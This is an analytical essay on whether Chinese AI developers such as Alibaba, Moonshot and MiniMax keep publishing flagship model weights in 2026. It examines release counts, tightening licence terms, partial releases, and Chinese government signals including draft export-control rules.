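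This explanation fits July but cannot be complete. Alibaba faced the same pressure in November, when K3.1 Pro's weights were already out, and responded by lowering prices. The Korean summary of the launch post reports that Qwen4-Max costs 25 per cent less than Qwen3.8-Max for ordinary input and 70 per cent less for input the service has recently processed. An open rival may force a company to respond, but the company can do so without opening its own flagship.

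A third possible reason for opening the model is to earn money from other companies that host it. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, businesses that earn more than $50 million a year from selling the model as a service, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence from Alibaba. Of the three explanations, only this one is supported by a company document. The terms show how Alibaba hoped to profit from opening the model, but it could have added them after deciding to open it for another reason.

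Alibaba had the same cloud business when it closed Qwen3.7-Max and when it opened Qwen3.8-Max, so that business does not explain the change. It gave the company reasons to do either. Keeping a model exclusive brings customers to Alibaba's servers. Opening it encourages developers to build on Qwen and then rent those servers for heavier work, which is how Wu has described the relationship, according to Jordamøn.

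The most likely explanation is that K3 made a closed Qwen3.8 hard to sell, and the licence offered a way to recover some of the lost revenue. Xi's speech may have made the decision easier. This explanation deserves only modest confidence because Moonshot's launch and the speech may be connected. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, called the K3 release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference.

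### The argument that China was going closed

In April 2026, soon after Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed, ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies were turning away from open models because they needed revenue. Its main evidence was the gap in funding between American and Chinese labs. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son, an early backer of Alibaba, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but very little on the labs. ChinaTalk wrote that small open models could help a company find customers abroad, but would not pay for the enormous data centres that future models need.

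Alibaba's plans support the point about incentives. Jordamøn reports that the company aimed for $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40 per cent a year, and that it had pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years.

A lab's need for money is weak evidence that it will close its models. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max's weights in August, and its AI revenue for July to September still more than doubled from a year earlier, to 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion), according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Revenue might have grown faster if the model had stayed closed, but opening it did not cause an obvious loss. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that Z.ai and other labs could raise prices because demand exceeded the computing power they had to serve it. A lab with more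 demand than it can serve loses fewer sales by publishing its weights.

ChinaTalk made three claims that the record from April to December can test:

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies are going closed | Of the ten later flagships with settled verdicts, nine opened | Wrong so far |
| Even an impressive DeepSeek V4 would not change the other labs' business position | Alibaba closed Qwen3.7-Max; most others were already opening their flagships | Probably right |
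| Open models will come from labs not quite at the Chinese frontier | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro led Chinese models and were open | Wrong |

The ten models are three each from DeepSeek and Moonshot and two each from Z.ai and Alibaba. Alibaba withheld the weights of one, Qwen3.7-Max, and the other nine were released. These four companies are the ones best known for open models, so the result does not cover ByteDance or Baidu.

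The prediction about V4 holds. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, and Alibaba almost certainly launched Qwen3.7-Max later, since it was still publishing small Qwen3.6 models two days before V4. V4 therefore did not lead Alibaba to release the weights of its next flagship. Z.ai and Moonshot released theirs, but both had been doing so before V4. ChinaTalk was wrong, though, to expect that the other labs' need for money would make them stop releasing weights.

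A reader replying beneath the article agreed with its direction but called the closures "the first blip in a long, slow transition" to a mixture of open and closed models. The reader thought this would take years because openness was still the default in Chinese AI. Some weeks later, a commenter on ChinaTalk wrote that the article was right about incentives but wrong about the outcome. The commenter said Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 as an open model and raised its API prices by 58 per cent in the same week. The commenter named the wrong licence for DeepSeek V4, so the price figure also needs checking, but Z.ai did combine an open release with a price rise in the same month.

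If "mixture" means that companies sell some closed models beside their open flagships, the reader was describing what Alibaba and Z.ai already did. If it means that a growing share of flagships will be closed, the figures so far do not support it. The seven developers withheld 3 of 17 flagships in 2025 (18 per cent) and 2 of 18 in 2026 (11 per cent). Withholding Qwen4-Max would raise the 2026 figure to 3 of 19 (16 per cent). Eight months of evidence is too little to reject a forecast about a change over several years.

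### Companies that were closed from the start

The closed flagships that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu released in 2025 mostly continued their existing practice, although they are often cited as evidence that Chinese labs are closing their models. The Strategist describes ByteDance as opening some models while keeping its best image and video generators closed. ByteDance also kept its main language models closed in 2025. It can therefore publish a good open model without changing its policy on flagships, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

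Baidu releases the weights of older models while selling access to its newest. It published the weights of Ernie 4.5 more than three months after launching it and has not published those of Ernie 5.0. Developers would welcome the Ernie 5.0 weights, but their release would be little evidence of openness if Baidu had replaced the model by then.

Tencent may be starting to open its flagship models. In 2025 it offered its flagship Hunyuan models only through its own cloud service, but the later comment on ChinaTalk lists an open preview of Hunyuan 3 among the releases of April 2026. If that preview was Tencent's most capable model at the time, Tencent opened its flagship in the same month that ChinaTalk described China as going closed. Confirming this requires checking the model's ranking and its download page, but the listing is enough reason not to assume that Tencent still keeps its flagships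 closed.

ChinaTalk suggests that these companies could afford to stay closed partly because American competitors do not sell freely in China. Anthropic estimated that cutting off Chinese users cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Customers who would have spent that money on Claude have to buy something else. Baidu therefore faces less competition from Anthropic, but it still competes with DeepSeek, whose models Chinese companies can download for free.

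ChinaTalk cited Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo as evidence of the new trend, but the model was never Z.ai's flagship, and Z.ai has continued to release the weights of its flagships. The Strategist reports that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily in May 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs". One would expect a company that follows this principle to keep some side products closed. GLM-5-Turbo would have become a warning sign only if its successor had become Z.ai's best model and also stayed closed.

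### Counting closed flagships in a row

These cases suggest checking whether a developer that used to release the weights of its best model has stopped doing so and, if it has, for how many flagships in a row.

The first part excludes companies such as ByteDance that have never released their flagship weights, as well as closed side products like GLM-5-Turbo. The second part separates a single exception from a lasting change.

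| Developer | Has it opened a flagship within 90 days? | Longest closed run since then | Closed run now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Yes, since Kimi K2 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax | Yes | 0 up to M2.7 | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba | Yes | 2 | 0, or 1 if it withholds Qwen4-Max |
| Tencent | Perhaps, with Hunyuan 3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Baidu | No, Ernie 4.5 took about 105 days | Does not apply | Does not apply |
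| ByteDance | None known | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Alibaba is the only company in the table known to have withheld a flagship after it started opening them. It has done so twice, first with Qwen3-Max and later with Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max. It released an open flagship after each of these closed runs, so one or two closed flagships in a row have not shown that Alibaba had stopped for good, though three would be a longer run than any it has reversed.

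Counting models alone can mislead, because a company could produce three closed "generations" in a single season by giving every update a new number. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max within about four months, then waited more than three months to launch Qwen4-Max. Measuring how long each closed run lasts is therefore useful too. The first lasted about five months, from September 2025 to February 2026, and the second lasted 133 days, from 2 April to 13 August 2026. If Alibaba has opened neither Qwen4-Max nor a better model by mid-April 2027, the current run will have lasted about as long as the first.

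Waiting for three closed flagships could take a year, and a business that depends on open Qwen models may want to prepare sooner. Until then, a forecaster can use Alibaba's base rate. The company withheld 4 of its 7 flagships with settled verdicts, or 57 per cent. Both times an open flagship had a successor with a settled verdict, Alibaba withheld the successor. Withholding Qwen4-Max, which follows the open Qwen3.8-Max, would be the third such case. It would be ordinary for Alibaba and would give little reason to expect the same from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

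## Reading licences, technical reports and partial releases

A developer can publish a flagship's weights and still restrict who may earn money from them, explain little about how it trained the model, or leave some of the model's abilities out of the download. Any of these could be a first step towards closure, or a substitute for it, since a company that can charge other firms for using its open model has less need to close the next one. In 2026 Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all put stricter licences on flagships. Moonshot and MiniMax still released the weights of the flagships that followed, and whether Alibaba will do the same is undecided.

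### How the licence terms changed

DeepSeek published R1 and V4 under the MIT licence, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.1. The licence requires only that copies include the copyright and licence notices. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is nearly as permissive.

These terms were looser than those of 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3 licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. They describe Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as restricted to research, but IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* gives its limit as 100 million monthly users, which suggests that companies with fewer users could use it commercially.

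Several developers tightened their licences in 2026. Kimi K2's licence had added one condition to the MIT licence, requiring very large products to display the model's name (Moonshot AI, 2025). K3's licence, which Willison (2026) noted is no longer called "modified MIT", keeps that requirement and adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model.

MiniMax tightened its terms and then partly loosened them. CIW lists M2's licence as MIT, and IntuitionLabs adds that large products had to credit the model. M2.7's licence banned all commercial use without written permission. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, businesses with less than $20 million in annual revenue can use M3 commercially without permission if they notify MiniMax once and display "Built with MiniMax M3". Users on MiniMax's Hugging Face page thanked the company for responding to complaints about M2.7.

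Alibaba dropped Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-Max but, as eWeek reported, kept it for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Who needs permission for commercial use | Who must display the model's name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V4, GLM-5.1 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
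| Kimi K3 | Hosting companies with over $20 million in annual revenue | As for K2, with exemptions |
| MiniMax M2 | Nobody | Companies with over 100 million monthly users or $30 million in annual recurring revenue |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Everyone | All commercial users |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies with over $20 million in annual revenue | All commercial users |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosting and AI work-assistant companies with over $50 million in annual revenue | Unconfirmed |
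| Tencent Hunyuan | Companies with over 100 million monthly users when Tencent released the model | Unconfirmed |

Tencent's test date favours growing companies, because one that passes 100 million users after the release does not need a new licence. But Tencent's 2025 Hunyuan licences excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, so a business in Paris could download the weights but had no right to use them. The K3 and M2.7 licences exclude no countries, although M2.7's bans military use everywhere. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) found no geographic limits in Qwen3.8-Max's licence either, despite speculation that it would have some.

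M2.7's terms are also hard to apply. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB allows free personal use, "including self-hosted deployment for coding", but counts any use intended mainly for commercial advantage as commercial. A programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write an app for sale seems to fall under both clauses. One user asked about this case on MiniMax's Hugging Face page.

### What a hosting company may do

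Suppose a hosting company earned $30 million over the past year and wants to sell API access to a Kimi model. K2's licence lets it download the weights and start selling. The company would have to display "Kimi K2" only if the product passed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The whole company currently averages $2.5 million a month.

For K3, the company has to work through the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*:

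1. **Is it selling "Model as a Service"?** The term covers giving outsiders access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. An API does this. Passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts does not count.
2. **Did it earn more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months?** The limit applies to all revenue, including that of affiliates, and not only to sales of Kimi. The company's $30 million is over the limit. So is a start-up with $1 million in sales if its parent company earns $25 million.
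3. **Does an exemption apply?** The company may use K3 internally, or buy access from Moonshot or one of its certified partners. Neither option lets it host K3 for customers on its own servers.

The company therefore needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, even its own chatbot. It can keep selling K2, because the new terms apply only to K3.

The same company would face different rules for other models, and its size matters:

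| Model it wants to host | $10 million annual revenue | $30 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.1 | No permission needed | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| Kimi K2 | No permission needed | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| Kimi K3 | No permission needed | Agreement needed | Agreement needed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No permission needed | No permission needed | Separate licence needed |
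| MiniMax M3 | Notify MiniMax | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls K3's threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. It predicts that Moonshot will take a share of revenue in its agreements with these platforms. Moonshot also needs the platforms, because it had too little computing power to meet demand for K3 and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

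The agreements create a legal risk in the United States. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban companies from running weights they downloaded, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to ban. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, and sanctions on Moonshot would make the contracts illegal. American customers could then lose every large host of K3 while the weights stayed on Hugging Face. This would not count as withholding under the 90-day rule, because Moonshot would still have published the weights.

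Companies that build products on a model face different limits from those that host it. K3's licence does not treat a product as a hosting service if the model only powers particular features. Qwen3.8-Max's licence is stricter because it also covers AI work assistants, including coding tools.

Cursor, an American coding tool, shows how hard even a mild licence condition can be to enforce. It built a model on Kimi K2.5, whose licence has the same display rule as K2's. Cursor's annual recurring revenue had reportedly passed $1 billion by November 2025 (Digital Applied, 2026), or about $83 million a month, four times the level at which the product must display the model's name. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the Kimi base. The licence covers derivative works, so the extra training does not obviously remove the duty,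 but Digital Applied considered the question unresolved. A contract signed in advance gives Moonshot a firmer claim than a display rule it must enforce afterwards.

### The price-war explanation

BestHub, a site for software developers, blamed the tighter terms of spring 2026 on a price war. The cloud services of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had started selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on other companies' open models. These services could undercut the companies that had paid to train the models.

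M2.7's licence fits this account, since its definition of commercial use specifically includes paid services and APIs built on the model. The financial incentive was real too. *China's AI firms scaled up on open source models*, a South China Morning Post article from April 2026, put Alibaba's cloud margins in single digits. OpenAI and Anthropic, which control who may serve their models, had margins of about 40 to 50 per cent. (Alibaba owns the newspaper.)

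The explanation works less well for Z.ai, which sold coding subscriptions in the same market but released GLM-5.1 under the MIT licence and raised prices instead. An earlier South China Morning Post report, which Hwang relayed for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, grouped Z.ai with Alibaba as companies trying to earn more from AI, but it was about proprietary models, not stricter licences on open ones.

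The price war may therefore have led MiniMax to change its licence, but not every developer changed theirs. The later licences for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also restrict hosts, which suggests that developers were still worried about competition from hosting companies. Alibaba had itself sold cheap access to other developers' models before it limited what rivals could do with its own.

### What developers explain about their models

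Technical reports can describe a model's architecture, training data, computing power and reinforcement learning method, but most leave something out. DeepSeek, for example, explained the stages of R1's training but did not release the training data.

Moonshot published a technical report with K3's weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* adds that it released some of the software it uses to run large models and AI agents. Moonshot claimed that K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, but this ratio doesn't show how much computing power the training took. For K3.1 Pro, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists more reinforcement learning on coding, 3D creation, financial research and long tasks. The list doesn't explain how Moonshot did this training.

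MiniMax described one component of M3, its sparse attention, in a separate paper. Sparse attention reduces computation by having the model compare each piece of text with only some of the others. Other developers can learn a lot from a paper like this without learning anything about the model's training data.

Alibaba published less about Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data, training methods and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed. Qwen's model card specifies the architecture down to the number of layers (92), but it gives only a blog post to cite. Alibaba had not disclosed even the size or architecture of the closed Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

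| | Weights published | Weights not published |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | R1, Kimi K3 | GLM-5V-Turbo |
| No technical report at launch | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max |

All four combinations of releasing or withholding a technical report and weights have occurred, so a report is weak evidence of whether weights will follow. A report helps other labs copy a company's methods, while weights let hosting companies sell its model. Z.ai could therefore explain GLM-5V-Turbo in detail without letting other companies host it.

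The difference between the two Qwen models arises partly because anyone who downloads weights can work out a model's size and most of its architecture, so Alibaba had little reason to hide these details once it had decided to publish. Leaving them out of a launch post is at least as much a result of withholding the weights as a warning of it. A change in one company's habits would be more informative, for example if DeepSeek launched a flagship without explaining its training. Five models are too few to show how often such a change comes before a company withholds weights.

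### Abilities missing from the download

The Qwen3.8-Max that people can download is not quite the model that Alibaba sells:

| | Download | Alibaba's hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Always on | Can be turned off |
| Default context length, in tokens | 262,144, extensible to about 1 million | 1 million |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | No | Yes |

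Qwen's model card calls the hosted Qwen3.8-Max the "official version" and reports benchmark scores under that name. The downloadable version might score lower, and only an independent comparison of the two would show whether it does.

Alibaba's flagship is better counted as opened, because the public received the full-size language model and the missing features are additions to it. A stricter reader could say that Alibaba published a reduced version and withheld the real one, which would raise its record from 4 of 7 flagships withheld (57 per cent) to 5 of 7 (71 per cent). The verdict should change if tests showed that the download was clearly worse at ordinary text tasks. A forecast question about Qwen4-Max should specify whether a text-only version would count.

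Moonshot did not hold back image input in this way. TechNode describes the downloadable K3.1 Pro as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text.

Developers can also leave out the base model, which is the model after its main training run but before further training turns it into an assistant. Companies that want to do the further training themselves prefer to start from a base model. The repository for Qwen3.8-Max contains only the finished model. There are too few documented cases to tell whether dropping a base model makes a closure more likely.

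A compressed release is easier to misread. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes for about 2.8 trillion weights, or roughly 4.5 bits per weight. At the commonly used 16 bits, the file would be about 5.6 terabytes. A developer can train a model to work well in compressed form, so the small file does not mean that Moonshot kept a better version. *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* (Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax trained M3.1 Flash this way.

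Safety work could create a more important difference between the model a developer publishes and the one it sells. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. If a developer published a model weakened in this way and sold a stronger one to selected customers, the published model would no longer be its flagship.

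### What followed these changes

| Change | Next flagship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax bans commercial use of M2.7 without permission | M3 | Opened, on looser terms |
| Moonshot requires large hosts of K3 to sign agreements | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opened |
| Alibaba restricts Qwen3.8-Max's licence and leaves out image input | Qwen4-Max | Undecided |
| Z.ai keeps the vision model GLM-5V-Turbo closed | GLM-5.2 | Opened |
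| Alibaba keeps Qwen3.5-Omni closed after opening Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.6-Plus | Withheld |

Only the last of these changes came before a known closure, and it gave almost no warning. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus within three days of each other, so both launches probably followed from the same decision.

Stricter licences have a better record, but a very short one. Both companies with a settled result released the weights of their next flagship. If a stricter licence led to closure half the time, two open releases in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. MiniMax adds a little more evidence. It launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October and published the weights four days later. Yang lists six cloud hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks, that supported the model from the day its weights came out, so MiniMax was evidently still working with hosting companies.

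These releases also supply data missing from the 2026 count. If M3's weights came out within 90 days of its launch, the seven developers usually associated with open models withheld 2 of 20 flagships, or 10 per cent.

Permissive licences have not been a reliable sign of continued openness. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and then withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, which a forecaster watching only the licence would have missed.

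If Alibaba withholds Qwen4-Max, it will be the first known case of a lab withholding a flagship model after releasing one under a stricter licence. That would still be weak evidence that the licence was a step towards closure. Alibaba had kept the model before Qwen3.8-Max entirely closed, so releasing Qwen3.8-Max under a restrictive licence was a move towards openness.

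## Reading signals from the Chinese government

Most of the closures so far have plausible commercial explanations, but a government order could close every Chinese lab's next flagship at once, including DeepSeek's. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop the releases, by law or by other means. Outsiders have more trouble telling whether it intends to. In July 2026, reports of planned restrictions and a speech in praise of openness came ten days apart.

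### Ranking the signals

An official signal deserves more weight if it concerns model weights specifically, if someone has to obey it, and if officials would find it hard to reverse.

| Signal, weakest first | Example | Who must obey? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Xi Jinping's "open source and openness", July 2026 | Nobody | What leaders want to be seen to support |
| Leak about a meeting | Reuters on the Ministry of Commerce talks, July 2026 | Nobody | Officials are considering the subject |
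| Expert proposal | Three tiers of control, May 2026 | Nobody | A form that a rule could take |
| Draft rule | Revised export catalogue, October 2026 | Nobody until it is final | Wording that ministries will defend in public |
| Rule in force | Registration of some technology exports, from 16 October 2026 | Exporters | What developers must do now |
| Blocked release | None publicly known | The developer | Officials will accept the cost of a closure |

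Leaks and expert proposals are signals of similar strength, and they are stronger evidence when they agree. A leak can show that officials are interested without revealing what rules they would write. An expert proposal supplies specific wording but doesn't show that officials are interested in it.

A strong signal can be evidence of something other than the withholding of weights. If a ministry requires exporters to register their exports, it clearly wants to know about them, but the requirement is little evidence of whether it will refuse any.

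### The Ministry of Commerce meetings

Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, reported for Reuters on 7 July that Chinese authorities had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to AI models with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export rules, led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. The two agencies and the three named companies did not answer Reuters' questions.

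The report relied on three unnamed people who were not authorised to speak to the press. They did not all support every part of it:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Officials and companies discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| The limits could apply to both closed and more open models | Two |
| The scope was still under discussion, and the limits might cover only future models | Two |
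| Officials discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence | One |
| Officials raised the possibility of new limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One |

Reuters could not learn how the restrictions would work, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. "Overseas access" also covers more than weights. A ministry could cut off foreign customers' API access, stop developers from publishing weights, or do both, and each would affect the release record differently.

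Other writers dropped some of this uncertainty when they repeated the story. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes the ministry's options as extending to a ban on public release. In Potkin's report, that option comes from a separate discussion among legal experts. Many newspapers also carried the Reuters text, but these reprints are not independent sources.

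Later in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported more specifically that the measures might enter the next revision of China's export-control catalogue. It also mentioned industry warnings about the effects of tighter controls. This was the more useful report for forecasters because it named a document they could check for the result.

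Two of the three named companies still released the weights of flagship models soon afterward. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 6 September. The meetings therefore did not immediately stop releases, though what the sources said is still consistent with a limit on later models.

### The tiered proposal

The discussion among legal experts took place in May 2026, at a roundtable on open-source AI held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. An official journal of the court published a summary. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute the proposal to Chen Bing of Nankai University, who suggested three tiers:

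1. **Filing.** Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator.
2. **Security review.** Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. **No public release.** Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

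A flagship like Kimi K3 fits most naturally in Chen's second tier, so the scheme would allow its release after a review. Whether the same would apply to stronger models depends on where the third tier begins, and the published accounts contain no test for that.

According to Potkin's summary of the roundtable, the most sensitive models might be restricted to domestic use. That restriction would be hard to enforce if the weights were publicly downloadable, since anyone in China could copy them to a server abroad. A domestic release would probably have to be limited to vetted organisations, so the flagship would still count as withheld under the 90-day rule.

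Other scholars have suggested sharper limits. Huang Li, for example, wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, covering any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or could help find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion might already cover several flagship open-weight models, since current models can find at least some flaws.

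Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on tiered governance, but they acknowledge that it had not entered legislation by August. Chinese scholars they cite were already arguing for versions of the idea in 2024 and 2025, while the open releases continued.

There were two better reasons to take it seriously. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of tiers to a general audience. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body had published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it responded to the worldwide spread of open models, covered their possible misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and included a method for grading risks. A tiered law would need a method like this to sort models.

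### Xi's speech at the World AI Conference

On 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Wall Street Journal and other commentators took this as an endorsement of open models, and some concluded that it settled the question.

Other evidence also supported that reading. Tan (2026), reporting from the conference in *China wants the world to use its AI*, wrote that China had also released a plan to promote its open-source models overseas. Twenty-nine countries joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and Cheung and Wang regard access to models as the main thing it offers them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that open models bring the Communist Party too many political advantages for it to drop them. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion,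 Aqib Zakaria suggested that Xi was telling labs that wanted to close their models not to do so.

Webster replied that Xi also asked for control in the speech. The first of Xi's four views on AI development was about openness, but in the second he called for awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended the speech with a call to guard against losing control of AI. Webster compares this with Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. Webster thinks the government embraces open models and has not yet decided how to balance them against security.

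The phrase is older and broader than the headlines suggested. Webster and The Strategist trace it to China's 2017 AI development plan, written before large language models existed in their present form. It has since covered research, data sets and cloud computing, and the state news agency Xinhua used it in March 2026 about chip designs. Chinese does not usually distinguish open source from open weights. Translation can also narrow the meaning. For example, CNAS quotes Xi as urging the world to "encourage open-source", without the vaguer word "openness".

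The statement from the chair of the conference's high-level meeting asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" and called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI development. The Strategist interprets the request as permission for a company to close its models if it needs the money. An order forbidding a company to open its models would also be in tension with that request.

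Jordan Schneider compared the speech with Xi's 2017 address at Davos, which presented China as open for business. Schneider said that within weeks of that address, China was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system. Irene Zhang, also on the podcast, argued that such speeches set a general direction and leave the specific rules to others.

The speech was reasonable evidence against a general ban in the following few months, because ministries seldom contradict the leader so soon and so openly. It was much weaker evidence about 2027. It was also little evidence of what companies would do. Two days after the speech, Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8, but in November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Beijing could also keep its promise to other countries with older or smaller models, since the slogan doesn't require flagships.

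### What Chinese law could stop

China already has several laws and regulations that relate to AI models, but the government would have to add to each one or interpret it broadly to stop a developer from publishing weights.

| Instrument | What it does | What it would need to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control catalogue | Lists technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions | An entry that covers the model, and a rule that uploading weights counts as an export |
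| Generative AI filing | Regulates AI services offered to the public in mainland China | A duty to file before publishing weights, with tests for dangerous abilities |
| Data security law | Gives the strictest protection to "core data" and the next strictest to "important data" | Proof that the developer trained the model on such data, and a rule that the weights carry the same limits |
| National security law | Gives the state broad powers against threats to its security | A decision that the weights themselves are protected, since a company publishing its own model has neither leaked nor stolen it |

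China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports is the closest fit for controlling the release of model weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue has a prohibited list and a much longer restricted list, and that other laws govern the review of restricted exports. Beijing revises the catalogue regularly, and in July 2025 it added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, a field in which China leads. The commerce ministry could still license every release of a model on the restricted list, but it could not license the release of one on the prohibited list.

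Filing already reaches the companies, all of which offer services in China, but its rules concentrate on political content. Zakaria doubted that regulators test for hacking or biological skills, so a dangerous model might reach the public before anyone in government knew what it could do. Zhang replied that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, probably keeps in close contact with the labs whatever the written procedure says. Lily Ottinger, who had spoken to Chinese researchers, understood that they would make models exactly as safe as the law required. If so, informal contact helps only when officials ask about dangerous capabilities.

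Beijing also tightened its rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology. Tan reports that since 1 July the government has had broad powers to block unauthorised transfers and unwind completed deals. It had already shown that it would act against a large company in April, when the state planner ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Unlike an acquisition, the release of a model's weights can't be undone, so any order to withhold them has to come before the upload.

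Officials may not need a new law to stop a lab from releasing model weights. A regulator can phone a company that depends on it for other approvals, and the company may comply without telling anyone. The lack of a legal power to block releases is therefore weaker evidence that releases will continue in China than it would be in a country where companies often take the government to court.

### What became of the July talks

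On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the export catalogue, as TechRepublic's July article had suggested they might. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI.

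The ministries said most AI technology would remain free to export. For language models, the proposed limits depend largely on the training data. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data, whatever their size. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) shortened this to a ban on "core large models", which could easily be misread as a ban on the most capable models. A developer that used neither core nor important data could build a very capable model without triggering either rule.

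EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. For weight releases, the draft's most important ambiguity is whether these controls apply only to specialised tools or to any general-purpose model with such skills. Ordinary flagship models would not be covered under the narrower reading, but under the broader one many future flagships would need a licence and some might be banned from export.

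AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the October draft's controls cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exclude access through APIs, websites and apps. In July, the sources had described limits on overseas access in general. Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a controlled model through its maker's servers, but publishing its weights might be forbidden. This would give a company already tempted to sell its flagship model only through an API another reason to do so.

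The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so models such as R1 and Kimi K3 are exempt. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that the first upload of a new model can count as an export.

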